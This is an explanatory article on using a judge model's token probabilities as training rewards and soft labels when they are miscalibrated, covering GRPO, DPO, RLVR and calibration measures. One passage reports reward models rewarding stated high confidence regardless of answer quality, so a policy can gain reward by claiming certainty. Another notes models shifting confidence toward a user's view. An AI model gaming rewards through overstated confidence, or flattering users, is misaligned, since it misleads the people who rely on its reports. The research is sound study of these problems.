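# Using language model token probabilities as training signals when the probabilities are miscalibrated

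## Token probabilities, rewards and calibration

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples the next token from those probabilities. People who train models use these probabilities as training signals because they cost much less than human grading.

A company that wants a model to answer medical questions better, but has no doctors to grade a million answers, can ask a second model, the judge, whether each answer is right. If the judge assigns probability 0.95 to the token "yes", the company can use 0.95 as the reward for that answer, as a soft label (a training target of 0.95 instead of 1), or as a supervision weight, which sets how strongly the example changes the model.

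A judge model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 95% of the verdicts to which it assigns a probability of 0.95 are correct. If only 75% are, the judge is overconfident. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant tends to make overconfidence worse. Whether this error harms what another model learns from the judge depends on how the training method converts the judge's probabilities into updates.

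### From raw scores to the probability of an answer

For each token $i$ in the vocabulary the network outputs a raw score, the logit $z_i$, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities because only the differences between scores matter. A token's probability is therefore relative to the other available tokens, and the probabilities sum to 1 even if every token is a bad choice.

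Temperature, $T$, divides the scores before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the two forms are equivalent. The right-hand form needs only the probabilities at $T = 1$, which helps when a provider releases probabilities but not logits.

An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a string of $n$ tokens, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and its logarithm is a sum:

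$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Code nearly always sums log probabilities, because the product of a thousand numbers below 1 can be too small for a computer to store. The product also shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give an answer a probability of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even though the model was equally certain at every step. A common fix is to take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, which is 0.9 in both cases but is no longer the probability of any event. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds that even in multiple-choice tests, measured confidence depends on choices such as which tokens count as the answer.

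### How a reward trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. It writes answers, each answer receives a reward $r(x, y)$, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences to score answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two as one objective with different sources for $r$. A judge's token probability can also serve as $r$.

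Left to chase reward alone, a policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

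The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance.

This objective has an exact solution, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in full. Both terms average over the policy's own answers, so they merge into the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution, the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to 1:

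$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory in 2007 and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

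If a judge overstates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the numerator and $Z(x)$ grow by the same factor, which cancels. Differences between the answers' rewards still affect the optimal policy, and a small $\beta$ magnifies them. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and the judge gives them 0.95 and 0.60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes A 97% of the time. With calibrated rewards of 0.75 and 0.55, it would write A 88% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the same two pairs of rewards give 59% and 55%, so the judge's error has little effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference model could write.

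Practical algorithms do not compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Instead, they sample some answers, score them, and adjust the policy slightly. Many RLVR implementations also set $\beta$ to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) justifies this by arguing that a reward model is accurate only on text close to its training data, while a rule-based checker stays accurate however the policy changes. A reward from a judge's probabilities seems much more like a reward model in this respect, so the argument does not apply to it.

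### The group-relative advantage

The most common way to do the nudging is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, 64 in that work, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's mean:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

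$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. In the basic form of the method, every token in the answer has the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, with the update scaled by the size of the advantage.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues for leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), because the division gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. With right-or-wrong rewards, these are the very easy and the very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, and Dr. GRPO's is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Other things equal, a prompt that one answer in eight gets right therefore counts 0.66 times as much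 as a prompt that half of them get right under GRPO, and 0.44 times as much under Dr. GRPO. Lambert is not sure the extra weight is a fault, because a hard prompt with a single right answer may be where there is most to learn.

Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation matters more when the rewards are probabilities. Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. After division, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A group with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gets the same advantages, although without division they would be ten times as large as the first group's. Dividing therefore keeps the update from shrinking when a judge squeezes all its scores into a narrow band, but it also magnifies differences of a few hundredths that may be noise. If all four answers are right, a checker gives them equal rewards and there is no update, whereas a judge's probabilities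 almost never tie, so there is nearly always an update.

### Calibration of what?

Calibration is always defined with respect to an event, and for language models that event can be chosen in several ways. Next-token calibration uses the event that a given token comes next. For example, among all the tokens to which the model gives a probability of 0.8, 80% should be the token that actually follows. This is enough when a single token is the whole answer, such as a judge's "yes" or "no" or a test-taker's letter, provided calibration is measured on the text of interest.

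For free-form answers it is not. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, take the question of the capital of France. A model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each string has its own probability. If these were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, no single string would show that the model writes some version of Paris 90% of the time. The relevant number is the sum over all strings with the same meaning:

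$$P(\text{meaning } k \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{with meaning}\, k} p(y \mid x)$$

The sum has too many terms to compute, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated it. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, extracted a short answer from each, and grouped the answers that matched. They used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right. For example, the largest group should be right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

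*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that the grouping step can also go wrong, and recommends scoring individual factual claims in long responses. Answer-level confidence is computed from token probabilities, so errors in those probabilities can carry over to it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) bases its method on this connection.

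An easier way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. The answer, such as "I am 80% sure", is called verbalised confidence. It is generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities behind the same answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions. Their calibration errors were about equal in English, but in African languages both were badly calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the verbalised confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

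Earlier comparisons disagree on whether token probabilities are the better signal, and Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Using five open models and four question sets, they held each model's answer fixed and measured its token probability (the geometric mean over the answer's tokens) after two different prompts. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The score was mostly too low after the bare question, and too high after the original prompt in all twenty combinations of model and question set.

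The ranking of the answers changed as well. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for verbalised confidence, so which signal ranks answers better can depend on the prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A developer who measures a judge's calibration under one prompt and then collects rewards under another has measured a different signal from the one used for the rewards.

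### Measures of calibration

Every standard measure of calibration takes a probability $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for each prediction, where $y_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Developers will usually have to compute these measures themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

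A reliability diagram sorts the predictions into bins by probability and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean probability. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin $b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\big|$$

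Expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on the choice of bins. It is also an average, and *BAS* (2026) criticises it for failing to reflect a small number of extremely overconfident mistakes.

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

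Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines as rules whose expected score is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong prediction at 0.99 scores 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under log loss. At 0.9999, the Brier score barely changes, since it can never exceed 1, while the log loss doubles to 9.2.

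The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the probabilities are ordered. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong prediction drawn at random, the right one has the higher probability. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

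Now an example with all of them. A judge delivers 100 verdicts. It gives 60 of them a probability of 0.95, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.60, and 22 of those are right. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.14$$

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{45(0.05)^2 + 15(0.95)^2 + 22(0.40)^2 + 18(0.60)^2}{100} = 0.2365$$

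If a model assigns a confidence of 0.67 to every verdict and 67% of its verdicts are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly zero, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. All the verdicts fall in a single bin, where confidence equals accuracy.

| Signal | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.2365 | 0.750 | 0.61 |
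| Constant 0.67 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.634 | 0.50 |
| Judge, relabelled 0.75 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.2115 | 0.613 | 0.61 |

The constant has a perfect ECE, but it is useless as a reward because every answer to a prompt gets the same score, which makes every advantage zero. ECE alone is therefore not enough to rank two signals as rewards. The Brier score and the log loss also rate the constant above the judge, because the penalty for the judge's inflated probabilities outweighs the benefit of distinguishing better verdicts from worse ones.

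Splitting the Brier score separates the charge from the credit. Write $q_b$ for the probability given in group $b$ and $\bar{y}_b$ for the share of that group that is right. The decomposition in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) is then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(q_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

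The judge has a calibration term of 0.025 and a refinement term of 0.2115, while the constant has 0 and 0.221. *Calibeating* (2022) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score that can be reached by changing the probability assigned to each group without changing which examples are in it. A correction fitted on labelled examples would change the judge's 0.95 to 0.75 and its 0.60 to 0.55, and the judge would then beat the constant on both proper scores. The same kind of correction can't improve the constant, because it has only one group and is already calibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) shows that proper scoring rules in general, including log loss, can be split into the same two terms.

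The relabelling leaves the AUROC at 0.61 because it does not change the order of the scores. AUROC is also an incomplete test of a reward signal, because it pools verdicts from all prompts, whereas the group-relative advantage compares only answers to the same prompt. A judge can get a high AUROC by giving high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones, even if it cannot tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

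## Choosing the model that supplies the probabilities

The judge can be a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from any stage of training, and developers of open-weight models often release checkpoints from more than one stage. Later checkpoints usually follow a grading instruction better, but their probabilities tend to match their accuracy less well. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and is called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions paired with good responses. RLHF and RLVR usually come last and optimise a reward.

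### Why pretrained models are often calibrated

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the log loss on each next token, which penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions where "yes" is right 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut that to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They have only partial proofs of this, but the assumption is fairly weak because it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall.

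The argument applies to text that resembles the training data. It also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss, but it gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or RLVR.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each answer was a single token. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a somewhat adversarial test of truthfulness. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

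A judge's task is closer to another of their tests, in which the model saw a question with a proposed answer and chose between "True" and "False". The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here too, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But people had written the proposed answers in that test. When the models assessed their own answers with no examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding up to 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. A developer who uses a pretrained model as a judge should therefore expect to put graded examples in its prompt.

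### RLHF and the single-temperature repair

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a policy that Anthropic had trained with RLHF from the same pretrained models. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 on a yes-or-no question becomes 0.86 and 0.95 becomes 0.76, while AUROC stays the same.

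OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had done similar damage to GPT-4's calibration. It compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D with the model's accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't undo. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed that the size of the shift after RLHF varies. They trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks. The value of 2.5 was found for one policy,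 so a developer should fit the temperature again for any other model.

### Instruction tuning or reward?

The before-and-after comparisons do not show which part of post-training does the damage, and later studies disagree about it.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute miscalibration to instruction tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, either on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, or on conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They measured the ECE of token probabilities on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU. Fine-tuning the whole network on Alpaca worsened calibration the most, and calibration got worse with each pass through the data. The human-written conversations worsened it less, perhaps because they were more varied, and so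 did LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model caused no significant further miscalibration.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which they had just found to protect calibration, and started from the model whose calibration had already degraded most. RLHF without LoRA, starting from a better-calibrated model, might have harmed calibration more.

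Two other comparisons point to the reward stage. Nakkiran and colleagues took three models from one family: the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

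Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers grows, and it includes no comparison between $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ and how often such an answer is right. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT models were better calibrated. The measure was the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, so it is not directly comparable with Zhu and colleagues' ECE.

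Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran the more controlled experiment in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B, separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data from seven tasks. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of a class label or, for open-ended questions, of the model's "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its own answer was correct. SFT reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO made the confidence less reliable.

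SFT can evidently improve or worsen calibration, because it fits the model's probabilities to whatever data it uses. Xie, Liu and Yao trained on examples from the tasks on which they then measured calibration. Zhu and colleagues made several passes through a narrow set of general instructions and tested on something else, so their result probably reflects narrow data and overfitting more than instruction tuning itself. Optimising a reward harms calibration for a different reason. Even with ideal data, calibration isn't part of the objective.

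### Reward models that favour confident wording

Another explanation concerns the confidence a model states in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their SFT predecessors gave a wider range of ratings.

To find out why, they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached random confidence scores to them. When the same answer appeared once with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and once with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. A policy trained on such rewards can get a higher reward by claiming to be certain, whatever the quality of its answer.

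*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in the wording of certainty and doubt. OpenAssistant's reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with an expression of certainty, and −1.86 to statements with an expression of doubt. Language models still favoured expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt at the maximum sampling temperature, so the temperature repair for token probabilities does not fix the bias in wording.

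Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, both for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. For each pair of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it attaches a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to each, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\big)$$

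The first term trains the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when confidence is high, and the second trains it to score a rejected answer higher when confidence is low.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer to get $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of past rewards, $\Delta r$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new reward is

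$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5), \qquad w = 2$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 gets a reward of 0.1 if the stated confidence is 0.9, and 0.9 if it is 0.1. High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. However, the method calibrates stated confidence against the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones, because it has no access to the truth.

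Both fixes gave lower ECE than ordinary PPO on six datasets, with similar or better accuracy. With Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M cut ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

Leng and colleagues' gains from PPO-M and PPO-C are in stated confidence, so they matter to a developer who plans to ask the judge for a number. Kadavath, OpenAI, Zhu, and Xie, Liu and Yao all measured token probabilities instead. A developer who reads token probabilities can't rely on the gains, because Leng and colleagues' results don't imply that either method would improve the probability that a judge assigns to "yes".

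### Overconfidence from verifiable rewards

RLVR removes the reward model, and with it the bias towards confident wording. The token probabilities become overconfident all the same. A small example shows why. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and on each of them answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the policy writes A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

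$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

Expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, where the policy is certain of an answer that is right 60% of the time, whereas log loss is minimized at $q = 0.6$. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the answer probability 0.6 lowers the optimum to $q = 0.92$, but many RLVR implementations omit the penalty.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested on the 2023 and 2024 AMC, an American mathematics competition, had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked it on AIME 2024, a harder competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. ECE can fall during training because accuracy rises, so they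 also calculated the error using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was present before this training began.

They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with an average confidence of 0.88. A 500-token solution would need an average probability of about 0.9997 per token to reach that level. They may have adjusted for length or scored only part of the text. The upward trend is informative either way, but the levels are not comparable with the ECE of a one-token verdict.

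Without a term to preserve variety, nothing in the objective stops a policy from putting all its probability on one right answer. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that every optimal policy does this, but that claim is too strong, because a policy that divides its probability among several right answers also gets the full reward. Their remedy is one of a family of rewards that train calibrated confidence directly.

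### When the ranking gets worse too

Recalibration can often correct overconfidence, but if training makes wrong answers more probable than right ones, adjusting the temperature cannot reverse that order. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* that group-relative training carries this risk.

They measure confidence in an answer $o$ by $c(o)$, the average log probability of its tokens, and rewards $R$ are 1 or 0. They drop GRPO's KL penalty and its division by the standard deviation, so that the advantage is $R_i - \bar R$. For a group of $G$ answers, the update then points in the direction

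$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla c(o_i)$$

The sum is the same, up to a constant factor, if it runs over pairs of answers:

$$\sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)\,\big(\nabla c(o_i) - \nabla c(o_j)\big)$$

Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing, and each pair with one right and one wrong answer contributes the gradient of the gap $t = c(\text{right}) - c(\text{wrong})$. GRPO therefore behaves as if it maximises the average gap, or equivalently minimises the loss $\phi(t) = -t$.

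AUROC, computed among answers to the same question, depends only on whether each gap is positive, so the average gap can grow while the ranking gets worse. Suppose two questions each have one right and one wrong answer, and both gaps are 0.1. The average gap is 0.1 and the AUROC is 1. If training changes the gaps to 1.0 and −0.2, the average rises to 0.4 but the AUROC falls to 0.5. The loss $-t$ is inconsistent with AUROC, meaning that driving it towards its optimum does not guarantee the best ranking.

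The proof removes a guarantee but does not show that the ranking must deteriorate. The evidence that it does deteriorate comes from training runs on mathematics problems, where the within-question AUROC fell steadily as accuracy rose under both GRPO and GSPO, a variant that works on whole sequences. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO overfitting easy examples and sharpening the whole distribution, which makes both right and wrong answers more probable.

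Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) instead replaces $-t$ with the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$, which is consistent with AUROC. Here $\tau$ sets how gradually a pair's influence fades as its gap grows. With $\tau = 1$, the pair with a gap of −0.2 has a weight of 0.55 and the pair with a gap of 1.0 has 0.27, so pairs in the wrong order influence training more. CAPO also skips right answers to which the reference model gives a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it gives a very high probability, since they may contain a small error in otherwise good reasoning. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math models, CAPO improved calibration by up to 15% at the 1.5-billion-parameter size, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's.

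All of this concerns the probability that a policy gives to its own worked solutions, so it is a direct warning against using those probabilities to measure correctness. For a separate judge that answers "yes" or "no", it is only a reason to check the ranking as well as the calibration.

### Verdicts after written reasoning

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which often improves accuracy. It also changes what the verdict's probability measures. The probability of "yes" to a prompt $x$ is an average over all the pieces of reasoning $\rho$ that the judge might write:

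$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_{\rho} P(\rho \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, \rho)$$

When a judge model reasons before its verdict, the probability of the verdict token is $P(\text{yes} \mid x, \rho)$, which depends on the one piece of reasoning $\rho$ that the judge wrote. That reasoning may already contain "so the final step is wrong", which nearly settles the verdict. The token's probability therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the judge would write. Suppose that 70% of the judge's possible reasoning ends in favour of the answer, with a probability of 0.99 for "yes", and 30% ends against it, with a probability of 0.01. The average is about 0.70, but any single piece of reasoning gives 0.99 or 0.01.

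A developer can estimate the average by sampling several pieces of reasoning and taking the mean. Eight samples take eight times the compute, and the standard error in this example is still large, at about 0.16.

Even a precise average may be miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's calibration depends on whether it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything. It can't do this on a hard problem, because the answer depends on the reasoning. In their experiments, pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems.

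### Pretrained or post-trained

Anyone who trains on a model's judgements has to pick a checkpoint, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI, its 2022 method for replacing human labels of harmfulness with labels from a model. Providers of closed models usually offer only the post-trained version, so this choice is mainly available with open-weight models.

A pretrained model is the safer source if the probabilities will go into training uncorrected and their actual values matter, as they do for soft labels. It works best when the verdict is a single token and the prompt lists the options and includes some graded examples. Its weakness is that it judges less accurately than a post-trained model. On TruthfulQA, for example, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at telling true statements from appealing false ones, and post-training improved it substantially.

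A post-trained judge is usually the better choice when the developer has enough labelled verdicts to fit a correction. Recalibration can correct inflated probabilities, but it can't separate good answers from bad ones if the judge gave them the same probability. If both checkpoints are available, the developer can run them on the same labelled answers and compare the refinement terms of their Brier scores, as well as their AUROC among answers to the same question.

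Post-trained models also differ from one another. Xie, Liu and Yao tested five of them, and the last column here gives the ECE when each model judged its own answers to trivia questions:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average AUROC | Average ECE | ECE on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 0.116 | 0.181 |
| Gemma3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 0.256 | 0.411 |
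| Gemma3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 0.159 | 0.231 |
| GLM4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 0.111 | 0.315 |

GLM4 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on average but the second highest on trivia. An average over other people's benchmarks is a poor guide to how well calibrated a judge will be on a particular task.

The score also depends on how the developer reads the judge's probabilities. Xie, Liu and Yao divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If a judge gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.05, with the rest on other openings such as "The", the raw score is 0.60 and the normalised score is 0.92. Normalising improved AUROC in all their classification tests, by as much as 33%. But their software retrieves only the 20 most probable tokens and assigns the rest zero probability. If "No" falls outside the 20, the score is exactly 1, so all answers for which this happens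 are tied and no later correction to the scores can separate them.

A 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense) found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it. A judge should therefore see the answer in the user's message. The message should not hint that the user believes the answer, because RLHF can also make models shift their confidence towards the user's view.

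A developer with labelled data and control of the weights can also add a round of SFT after the reinforcement learning, as Xie, Liu and Yao did. For the open-ended tasks, they trained the model on its own correct solutions. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's original solutions reduced it to 83.1%. They trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so a judge for another task would need labelled examples from that task.

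## Training reward models and critics on a judge's probabilities

A reward model learns from comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In ordinary RLHF, people supply the labels. A language model judge can supply them instead, and its token probabilities show which answer it prefers and how strongly.

### From a verdict to a soft label

The judge's prompt contains a conversation, a criterion and two answers marked (A) and (B). It ends with words such as "The answer is:", so that the next token should be one of the two letters. The developer reads the probabilities of both letters and normalises them, as with "Yes" and "No". For example, (A) might get 0.90 and (B) 0.10.

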